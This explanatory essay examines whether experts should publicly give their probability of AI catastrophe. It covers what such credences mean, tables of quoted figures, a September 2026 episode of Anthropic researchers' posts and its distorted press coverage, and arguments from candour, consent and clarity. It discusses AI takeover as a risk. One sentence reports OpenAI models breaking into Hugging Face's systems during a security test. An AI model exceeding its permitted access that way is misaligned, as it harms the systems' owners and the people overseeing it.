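# Should experts state their personal probability of AI catastrophe in public?

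## What people mean when they state a probability of AI catastrophe

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's own estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe. That term usually covers human extinction, as well as futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their future or have lost most of humanity's potential. Researchers, company executives and journalists now quote figures ranging from almost zero to almost 100 per cent in interviews and on social media.

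People disagree about whether experts should state their personal probability of AI catastrophe in public. Some think an expert who privately believes there is a sizeable chance of disaster should say so publicly. Others think a percentage makes a guess seem more authoritative than it is, and that experts should withhold it or describe the danger in some other way. Still others think it depends on who is speaking and to whom. The disagreement is partly ethical, but much of it depends on what kind of claim the percentage is.

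### Three ways of arriving at ten per cent

A weather service typically estimates the chance of rain by running a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions, counting the runs that produce rain, and correcting the result against its earlier forecasts. It does this every day and learns the next day what happened. After a few years, anyone can check whether it rained on about one in ten of the days with a 10% forecast. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and outcomes *calibration*.

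An engineer who reports a 10% failure rate for a valve has a simpler basis for the number. The engineer might have tested a thousand valves and seen a hundred break. A buyer can use this measured frequency to estimate the next valve's chance of failure, to the extent that the next valve resembles those tested. Statisticians call such a set of similar cases a *reference class*.

When a researcher states a p(doom), or probability of AI catastrophe, of 10%, the figure is a *credence*, or subjective probability, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a person believes something. It isn't based on a record of past outcomes or on repeated tests. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, compares it to a sports bet. Someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at odds of 4 to 1, even if the two sides have never met. The explainer adds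 that such numbers can change with what the speaker happens to be thinking about, even without new information.

Some of the uncertainty about a coin toss or radioactive decay comes from the process itself, and statisticians call it *aleatoric*. The uncertainty in P(doom), by contrast, is mostly *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and can shrink as people learn more. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to control a system more capable than people, or what companies and governments will do as one comes near. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% figure inside an AI laboratory "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty".

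Humanity has never gone extinct, so any reference class for human extinction has to consist of looser analogies. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against stating probabilities of AI catastrophe, draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to argue that the choice of analogy then determines the probability. Extinction through AI could be described as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and the essay finds no principled way to choose between them. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, nevertheless collected sets of events that an AI takeover might plausibly resemble. He did not present his results as final and encouraged readers to adjust them by intuition.

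In 1921, the economist Frank Knight made a related distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they understand the situation too poorly to do so. Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, reply that a person always has some degree of belief and can always express it. It seems right that a sincere speaker has a number to report, but this doesn't establish how much a listener can learn from that number about AI, as opposed to about the speaker.

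### From a forum comment to an interview question

The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to reasoning and, increasingly, to AI risk. The suspicion that such figures serve the interests of those who announce them is nearly as old. In another comment there in 2010, Tyler used the term to argue that organisations that exist to warn of doom attract money in proportion to how likely doom appears. He concluded that they will promote high values and are poor sources for anyone who wants the real value.

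For more than a decade, only insiders used the expression. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it in late 2021 in a published discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gave people in those circles a quick way to learn each other's positions before the real argument began.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and his colleague Yoshua Bengio began to voice similar fears. That July, *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC News, described "What's your p(doom)?" as a question experts had lately been asking each other, half as a joke. Journalists began asking it too. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist. The interviewer asked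 whether that meant zero, and Khan answered, according to AISafety.info, "no, no, more like 15%". Liron Shapira built a recurring segment of the online programme *Doom Debates* around the question, and in 2024 an Australian rock band named its record label after it. The wider public learned of the practice of stating such probabilities only in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

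### Eight figures that do not share a scale

Lists of p(doom) values circulate widely, usually as names paired with percentages. *List of p(doom) values*, published by the campaign group PauseAI, orders its entries from high to low but cautions that speakers define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon. The table below gives the outcome and time horizon each percentage refers to, as far as the speakers' statements allow.

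| Speaker | Date | Figure | Event | Time frame | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | April 2024 | under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none given | none given |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | by 2120 | none |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | three decades | none given |
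| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | July 2023 | about 20% | "it turns out catastrophic", human misuse included | human-level AI within a decade | none given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | none given |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023 | about 50% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | within ten years of powerful AI | someone builds powerful AI |
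| Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution | October 2026 | 50% | AI catastrophe | none given | someone creates superintelligence |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2022 and later | over 95% | AGI kills everyone | none given | left implicit |

People use "doom" to mean very different outcomes. Amodei's phrase to Axios, "really, really badly", need not mean that anyone dies. Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, published separate numbers in 2023. He gave about 50% for an irreversibly damaged future and about 20% each for human extinction and an AI takeover, which partly overlap. A list that prints only the 50% may lead readers to think it was his probability of extinction. His September 2026 warning gave no number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him on a "meaningful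 risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* points out that "doom" can cover both the death of every living person and a future in which everyone born lives very well but humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value that a strict utilitarian thinks possible.

People who expect the same outcome can therefore seem to disagree. Replying to King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Vladimir Nesov imagined two speakers who both expect humanity to lose control of its future to AI and both doubt that AI will kill everyone. One counts the loss of control as doom and reports 90%, while the other counts only extinction and reports 5%. Each concludes that the other is badly mistaken about AI.

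Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe cover different periods. King's list of possible readings includes death within five to ten years and death within 80 to 200, and he notes that one podcaster apparently means at any point in the indefinite future. Ord's 10% covers a century. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues report Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of extinction within three decades. If each risk were spread evenly over its period, which neither man proposes, Ord's figure would be about 1% per decade and Hinton's, taken at 15%, about 5%. A list that leaves out the periods makes the two figures look similar. Elon Musk's much-repeated figure covers an even shorter period. Asked about killer robots annihilating humanity, he answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", on a time frame of five to ten years, according to AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned*.

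**On what condition.** Irving, who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute before co-founding the research organisation Resolution, gives 50% only for a world in which someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In an interview with Reed (2026) he described the "phase shift" he expects as models pass human intelligence. His figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another. If catastrophe can come only by way of superintelligence, the relation is

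P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence).

Ord has given both an unconditional and a conditional figure. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a catalogue of individual estimates by the research group AI Impacts, lists his probability of catastrophe by 2120 as 10%. It also lists his 20% probability that humanity will not remain in control of its future if something more intelligent than people arrives this century. The two are consistent if that arrival has about an even chance. A reader who saw only one of them would misjudge how worried Ord is by a factor of two.

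An estimate can also depend on how much people do to reduce the danger. In 2019 the researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without work by safety researchers, 30–40% with a middling effort and 10–20% with the best effort. Someone compiling a table of p(doom) estimates could list any of these ranges as Gleave's.

### Tracing the figures back

Some entries on the lists are based on statements that were not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, often appears with 10–90%. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone whose odds of an AI takeover, in one particular scenario, fell below 10% or above 90%, which was a comment on other people's overconfidence. Christiano's 10% from 2019, in the AI Impacts catalogue, is an estimate of how much worse the future is,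 on average, because of failures to align AI. Press reports pair LeCun's figure of under 0.01% with the remark that an asteroid is more likely to wipe people out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he called any guess a wild one and p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is compatible with a probability well above 0.01%.

Bengio has given the probabilities behind his 20% estimate. He told ABC News that he gave a 50% probability to human-level AI within a decade, more than 50% to AI or its users then turning the technology against humanity at scale, and "maybe 50 per cent" to holding off such attacks. These give 20% if the second probability is about 80% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2). A modest change to any of them would change the result, but critics can at least see which one they disagree with.

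Hinton's usual estimate of 10–20% takes other people's opinions into account. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of a book co-written by Yudkowsky, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. He added that he doesn't usually say so because others think it is lower, and that 10–20% reflects the opinions of everybody he knows. The higher figure is an *independent* estimate, based only on his own reasoning, while the lower is an *all-things-considered* estimate, which also gives weight to disagreement. Both are sincere, and a newspaper that doesn't specify which kind it wants will get whichever one the speaker thinks appropriate.

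Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability at 99.99%. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% cuts humanity's chance of survival from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, and it is hard to think of evidence about an unprecedented event that could support such a fine distinction. Critics call this *spurious precision*, meaning that a figure is more exact than the evidence, or the speaker's own belief, warrants. Round numbers can have the same problem. AI Impacts notes that several contributors to its catalogue described their estimates as quick and dirty, or as varying from day to day.

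Even well-informed people who define the catastrophe in the same way can give very different probabilities. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems able to plan and act strategically. He split the question into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it, from whether such systems become feasible (65%) to whether the resulting loss of human power would amount to an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six probabilities gave about 5%. Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute, used the same steps, event and date and reached 77%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's figure. By the following year, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%.

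### Odds on catastrophe before AI

People were giving odds on disaster before they worried about AI. John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in war at between one in three and even, but the public learned this only afterwards, from a memoir by his adviser Theodore Sorensen. The astronomer Martin Rees published his own estimate in *Our Final Century* (2003), giving present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. Ord likewise published his estimate of one in ten for AI in a book, *The Precipice* (2020), with several hundred pages of argument around it, far more than accompanies an answer to "What's your p(doom)?" on a podcast.

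None of these figures can be tested the way rain forecasts can. One dry day does not refute a 10% chance of rain, but forecasters make new predictions every day, and these build up a record of their accuracy. With p(doom) there is only one trial. If the century passes safely, that outcome fits an estimate of 10% and fits 60% nearly as well. If it does not, there may be nobody left to check. Hinton told CNN, in a remark quoted by Axios, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", yet he still gives his own estimate when people ask. This raises the question of what experts owe the public when they give sincere estimates that nobody can verify.

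## The September 2026 statement that reached the general public

The estimate that brought p(doom) to the general public came in a reply to a colleague's resignation. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

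Further down the thread, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers earnestly believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that senior people who spoke carefully to the press had told him privately that they were afraid. He gave no probability. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure on it, but not fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

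Evan Hubinger replied the same evening. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced his post, which began by saying Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that the company had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track" to do so. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want.

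He also limited the claim, writing that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and he thought this was happening faster than expected. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how such systems might wipe people out.

A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, leads work on scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Posting "in a personal capacity", Marks wrote that developers kept going because of commercial incentives and a belief that they were racing less responsible rivals. Many of their staff, Marks added, "desperately want to slow down". The three researchers made different claims about the danger:

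| | Coxon | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose belief | "the people building AI" | "we" for the possibility, "I personally" for the number | "AI developers" |
| Event | AI kills everyone | AI kills all humans | human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" |
| Period | by the end of the decade | within the next decade | possibly "in the next few years" |
| Probability | none given | over 10% | none given |

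### How the posts spread

Coxon's post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, according to Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on an interview with him that day, put the count at over 115 million, and Forlini (2026) at over 150 million by Thursday afternoon. One person can view a post several times, so these counts don't measure the number of readers. GDN Online reported more than 10 million views for Hubinger's reply. Far fewer people therefore saw the figure in Hubinger's own words than saw Coxon's post, which didn't include one. Many of the rest will have learned of it from news reports or other people's posts.

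Fortune (2026) observed that more senior and better-credentialed people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought this statement reached the general public mainly because of its timing. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. That incident and AI's recent results in mathematics had led more people outside the industry to pay attention.

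Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also asked AI safety groups to amplify the thread. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another critic of the AI companies, came out on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert understood why this looked like a coordinated campaign, but concluded that nobody involved, including Coxon, had expected the posts to spread so widely.

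### Responses from Anthropic, researchers and officials

Anthropic at first declined to comment. A spokesperson then told reporters that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson also called for a "lawful, verifiable way" for AI companies to pace their releases together. In the remarks City AM quotes, the spokesperson neither endorsed nor disputed Hubinger's figure.

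Some prominent researchers supported the warning. Hinton told the BBC, according to Semafor, that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk of human extinction. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that Wednesday, wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it". Axios quoted him as adding that "most people could die" if that happened. He gave no percentage for either outcome.

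Others rejected the estimate or wanted to talk about something else. Lambert thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he did think people should debate the chances of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that the posts had shocked her and that some of it could be "PR and marketing" before the two companies' stock market debuts. Security specialists interviewed for the *Scientific American* report *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* were more concerned with break-ins that had already happened. One of them, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, declined to predict the future but said that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start.

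In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to call for a treaty on superintelligence, citing Hubinger's comments. Jones acknowledged that opinions on the warnings ranged from fear for humanity to suspicion of "marketing hype", but wrote that governments had to step in "either way".

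Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He said in interviews that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly", because serious people in the industry had publicly said that human extinction was possible. Hubinger does not appear to have revised his figure or shown how he reached it. Neither man replied to *Scientific American*'s questions.

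### How the number changed in the retelling

Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is 2030 at the latest. Axios combined the two in the opening line of its first report, writing that all three researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* introduced Hubinger's reply as reaffirming Coxon's point about the end of the decade. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses "within the decade" in the line under the headline and "within the next decade" in the article itself.

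The change of date affects the size of the risk. Suppose someone gives exactly 10% to extinction within ten years and thinks the danger is the same every year. Their probability of extinction by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, would be about 4%. If they instead gave 10% to extinction by the end of 2030, and expected the danger to continue at the same rate, their probability for the full ten years would be about 22%. Hubinger did not say how he spread the risk over the decade, so nobody can work out his figure for 2030 from his post.

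The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes the figure to Coxon, who had not given one. The summary directly below it correctly credits Hubinger with odds above 10% within the next decade. A reader who saw only the headline would have the wrong person, the wrong date and a slightly wrong number. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* got the figure right but called Hubinger a former Anthropic employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon. Hubinger still led the company's alignment science team when he posted.

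Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound, which someone could truthfully state whether they thought the chance was 11% or 40%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" and so turned the bound into a single estimate. The article's summary also said that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached. His figure presumably allows for both the possibility that people develop good safeguards and the possibility that they don't. If safeguards reduce the danger at all, his probability for a world without them would have to be higher than his overall figure.

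A later Axios explainer left out the number, reporting that AI researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. A non-zero chance could be as low as one in a billion, so readers couldn't tell from that phrase whether the risk was large enough to be news.

People acknowledge or admit things that are true, so these verbs present an estimate as an established fact. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept Hubinger's figure and time period in the headline. But in the web page's title, which browsers typically display, Fox Business wrote that a "Senior Anthropic official admits" the extinction risk is greater than 10 per cent, although Hubinger had written "I personally think".

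### A chance that AI could

In Hubinger's post, "could kill all humans" and ">10%" are in separate sentences. The most common change was to join them, as many outlets did, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) also put quotation marks around the combined sentence, which Hubinger never wrote.

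"Could" expresses a possibility, meaning that something is able to happen. A percentage measures how likely it is to happen. Taken literally, "a 10% chance that AI could kill us" is a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, and that is a different quantity from the chance that it does so. The two are related as follows:

P(AI kills everyone) = P(AI becomes able to) × P(AI kills everyone, given that it is able to).

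Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI ever becomes that capable and a 20% chance that it kills everyone if it does, so their probability of extinction is 2%. A second person is sure that AI will become that capable and gives a 10% chance that it then kills everyone, so their probability of extinction is 10%. Read literally, the headline describes the first person, whose probability of extinction is a fifth of the second's. Hubinger's estimate is more like the second person's 10%, since he was estimating the chance of the event itself.

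His wording made the mistake easy, because the "it" in "I personally think it is >10%" can only refer back to the sentence about what AI *could* do. But "within the next decade" suggests that he meant the chance of AI actually killing everyone in that time. *Scientific American* read it this way and reported the chance "of artificial intelligence killing all humans", which leaves out "could" and is no longer than the other wordings.

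### What reporters inferred about Anthropic

Hubinger used "I personally" for the number but "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, and he did not say who "we" were. Constantin took the word to mean Anthropic's staff, which is a natural reading. But neither Hubinger nor Coxon cited a survey, and the post is not evidence that Anthropic's employees in general put the risk above 10%. Lambert, who knows many people in the industry, thought a substantial group of employees at the leading AI companies held views like Coxon's, but he was not sure they were a majority.

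The remark about having no plan also became stronger when paraphrased. Hubinger's phrase "not clearly on track" leaves open that Anthropic might be on track without anyone being able to tell. Stanciuc quoted the post accurately but then paraphrased it as meaning that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding" a plan. Marks described something closer to a partial plan, which was to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align current systems.

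The computer scientist and author Cal Newport drew the strongest conclusion about the company, treating the posts as a threat from Anthropic itself in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. But Coxon had already resigned when he posted, Marks had said he was writing as a private individual, and Hubinger had given the number as his own opinion.

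## The case for saying the number

Hubinger could have agreed with his colleague that AI might kill everyone and left out the percentage. People who think experts should give a figure have four main reasons. An expert who keeps a worrying estimate private may mislead the public. People exposed to a danger are entitled to know how large its makers think it is. Words such as "possible" are too vague to replace a percentage. Giving a number leaves other people free to decide what to do about the danger. These reasons have different premises, so refuting one doesn't refute the rest.

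### Candour

A researcher who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone might tell an interviewer only that there is "some risk". The statement is true, but many listeners will assume the researcher means a far smaller chance. The argument from candour assumes that speakers are responsible for false beliefs they can foresee their words causing, at least when the subject is important and a correction would be easy. It also assumes that vague words about AI catastrophe do cause false beliefs. If both assumptions are right, the researcher should either give the 10% figure or correct the impression some other way.

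A researcher who says "I have an estimate, but I'd rather not give it" is neither lying nor misleading anyone. Lying means stating something one believes to be false, for example that the risk is negligible. Misleading means creating a false belief by other means, often with true statements. The listener in this case learns less than they wanted but doesn't form a false belief. A refusal can still mislead if the speaker also reassures the audience. If the senior people whose private fears Coxon described sounded calm in public, they misled people, even if every sentence was accurate.

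Hinton's usual answer of 10–20% is his sincere all-things-considered estimate, so it isn't a lie, but someone who wants to know what he himself makes of the evidence will probably misunderstand it. In 2024 he avoided this by also giving his higher, independent estimate, which took him a few sentences.

Some evidence supports the second premise, though not in the expected direction. In *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff describes a 2005 survey about avian flu. The epidemiologist Larry Brilliant had called a meeting of public health and technology experts, and Fischhoff's team asked both groups how likely the H5N1 virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts said about 10%. The technology experts, who were very capable but knew little about flu, gave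 higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they had probably noticed how worried the specialists were and assumed the probability must be high. But the specialists could be very worried at 10%, because the expected death rate in the survey was 15% among those infected. Fischhoff did not find the 10% figure anywhere in the extensive press coverage.

In this case, people who didn't hear the number overestimated it. Listeners seem to infer a number from the speaker's tone, so an anxious expert who withholds a figure may cause more alarm than the figure would have. Withholding it can also hurt the expert's reputation. When no pandemic arrived, anyone who had seemed to imply a 70% chance looked alarmist, while an expert on record as saying 10% had nothing to explain.

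In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) uses the first premise to object that a sincere number can create a false belief, just as "some risk" can. Most of the probabilities people meet in daily life, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from a well-understood procedure, so when a researcher at an AI company says 20%, ordinary listeners assume that figure does too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure.

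The speaker can deal with this by explaining where the figure came from. A researcher might say that it is a personal judgement, that no model or record supports it, and that well-informed colleagues give very different figures. Valentine admits he has no great solution, but his first suggestion is also to clarify the situation. But the explanation often gets lost, as when some headlines dropped Hubinger's "I personally think". Experts who know how headlines work can foresee this too, so if they want to be candid, they have a reason to state the number where the explanation will stay attached to it.

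### Consent and the aircraft comparison

The argument from consent is about the people who build AI. It has three premises:

1. People who must bear a serious danger that others create are entitled to know how large those others believe it to be.
2. AI companies are creating such a danger, and everyone bears it, including people who never use their products.
3. The probabilities that the companies' own researchers privately hold are part of what the companies know about its size.

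Surgeons tell patients the odds before operating, and a patient who dislikes the odds can refuse, but no individual can refuse to live in a world with superintelligence. The public can consent only collectively, through voters and legislators who can restrict what AI companies do. Coxon made a version of this point in complaining that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Most people would want to hear this, and would think badly of a safety chief who believed it and kept quiet. The chief is warning about future aircraft rather than the one about to take off, which matches Hubinger's view that the risk from present models was low.

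However, an aircraft maker's figure would normally be a failure rate, while Hubinger's is a credence, or degree of belief. Suppose first that the safety chief has measured a failure rate of one crash in every ten flights. A passenger who takes ten flights then has about a 35% chance of surviving them all (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Now suppose that the aircraft has never flown, and the chief is 10% confident that the design has a hidden flaw that would bring down every aircraft of that type on its first flight. Out of a thousand first flights, the chief gives a 90% probability to no crashes and a 10% probability to a thousand, so the average is still a hundred. The chief's probability that a given passenger's flight will crash is 10% in both cases, so the passenger has as much reason to want the figure in this case, where it is a credence, as in the first.

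The passengers have less reason to trust the chief's estimate of a hidden flaw than a measured failure rate. Anyone with access to the crash records can confirm the failure rate, but another engineer could study the same drawings and put the chance of a flaw at 1%. The passengers have more reason to ask for a delay over a possible hidden flaw, because an inspection might show whether it exists, while more test flights would only confirm a failure rate the chief has already measured. The AI case is closer to the hidden flaw, but with all of humanity at risk. Whether a delay would help depends on how much researchers could learn about advanced systems before building them.

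Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, gives a reason to think the comparison with aviation fails. Most non-technical people, including journalists, will assume that a figure from the head of alignment science at Anthropic is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a record of predicting one. Passengers would take the safety chief's word because aviation has decades of crash investigations behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is blunter, joking that people who find the question too complicated can "just make up a number". On this view, giving people a guess they will mistake for a measurement makes their consent less informed.

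This is a good reason to doubt that the chance of catastrophe is really 10%, but a weaker reason to withhold the figure. Passengers would also want to know if the safety chief had no data, believed the aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of killing them, and worked for a company that was going ahead anyway. They would learn something about the company, even if they learned nothing about the aircraft. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can likewise reject the second premise as it stands and still think it matters that the builders believe they are creating such a danger. This reply supports disclosure only by people who build AI or work for those who do, because an outside academic's estimate reveals nothing about how AI companies behave.

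People would also need more than this figure to give informed consent. A patient who knows the risk of an operation, but not the risk of going without it, can't make an informed choice. A single probability of extinction doesn't show how much lower the risk would be if one company stopped while its competitors carried on, or what people would lose as a result. If researchers are right that a competitor would move faster, the public needs at least two probabilities to judge a company's decision, one for if it continues and one for if it stops.

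### Clarity

The third argument is that listeners need to know roughly how likely a danger is in order to act sensibly on a warning, and words don't convey this. People attach very different probabilities to the same word, often without noticing, whereas 10% is the same quantity for everyone. An expert who wants others to know their estimate should therefore state it as a number.

The best-known example of people attaching different odds to the same words comes from American intelligence. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) describes an estimate that he and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates issued in March 1951. It concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65–35 in favour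 of an attack, which surprised the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the other Board members what odds they had in mind when they approved the wording. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

They had all agreed on a sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely. This disturbed Kent more than the failure to get through to the State Department. It was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and he wondered whether the Board had ever really agreed on any of the others. With his colleague Max Foster, he drew up a chart that tied a few phrases to numbers:

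| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought that writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general sense, and one of them accused him of "bogus precision". Kent conceded that many readers were poets too, and that a precise writer might fail to reach them. "I am not reconciled," he wrote, "I deplore it." *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. The CIA's introduction to Kent's essay acknowledges that his efforts to put numbers on these judgements "did not prevail".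 As late as 2007, an American intelligence estimate on Iraq explained that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Kent's chart shows why even agreed words would work badly for AI. It puts a 10% chance under "almost certainly not", so a researcher who followed it would have to describe a 10% chance of human extinction as "AI will almost certainly not kill everyone". Few people would hear that as a warning. Kent himself wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a reader who sees the word "improbable" will probably take a much more negative view than the writer intended. Words for low probabilities tend to suggest that the listener can stop worrying. A speaker who gives a percentage can make clear that something is unlikely but still far too likely to ignore.

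*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, defends giving numerical probabilities to events that have never happened. Alexander imagines a team of experts who report that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would apply to reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though reaching Andromeda would take entirely new physics. The team could invent more precise phrases and define each one, or it could say "about 5%". Space agencies may well want to act differently on a 5% chance than on a 25% chance, though both are "unlikely".

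Alexander also replies to people who think that nobody should give a probability for something they know so little about. He compares a fair coin, a coin that is biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process whose outcomes are arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although the speaker knows a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the third. The 50% describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and a listener can ask separately how much evidence the speaker has. Verbal answers also leave out the amount of evidence. People answer "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism and "no" when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, although scientists have studied only the first question.

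This seems right about what a probability is, but it leaves the listener with a follow-up question that headline readers can't ask. Alexander also says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give 50%. That depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. If the options are "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", equal shares give 50%. If the person splits the second option into "AI turns out well" and "AI never amounts to much", equal shares give 33%. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, because, as he points out, nobody is in that position. People know, for example, that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

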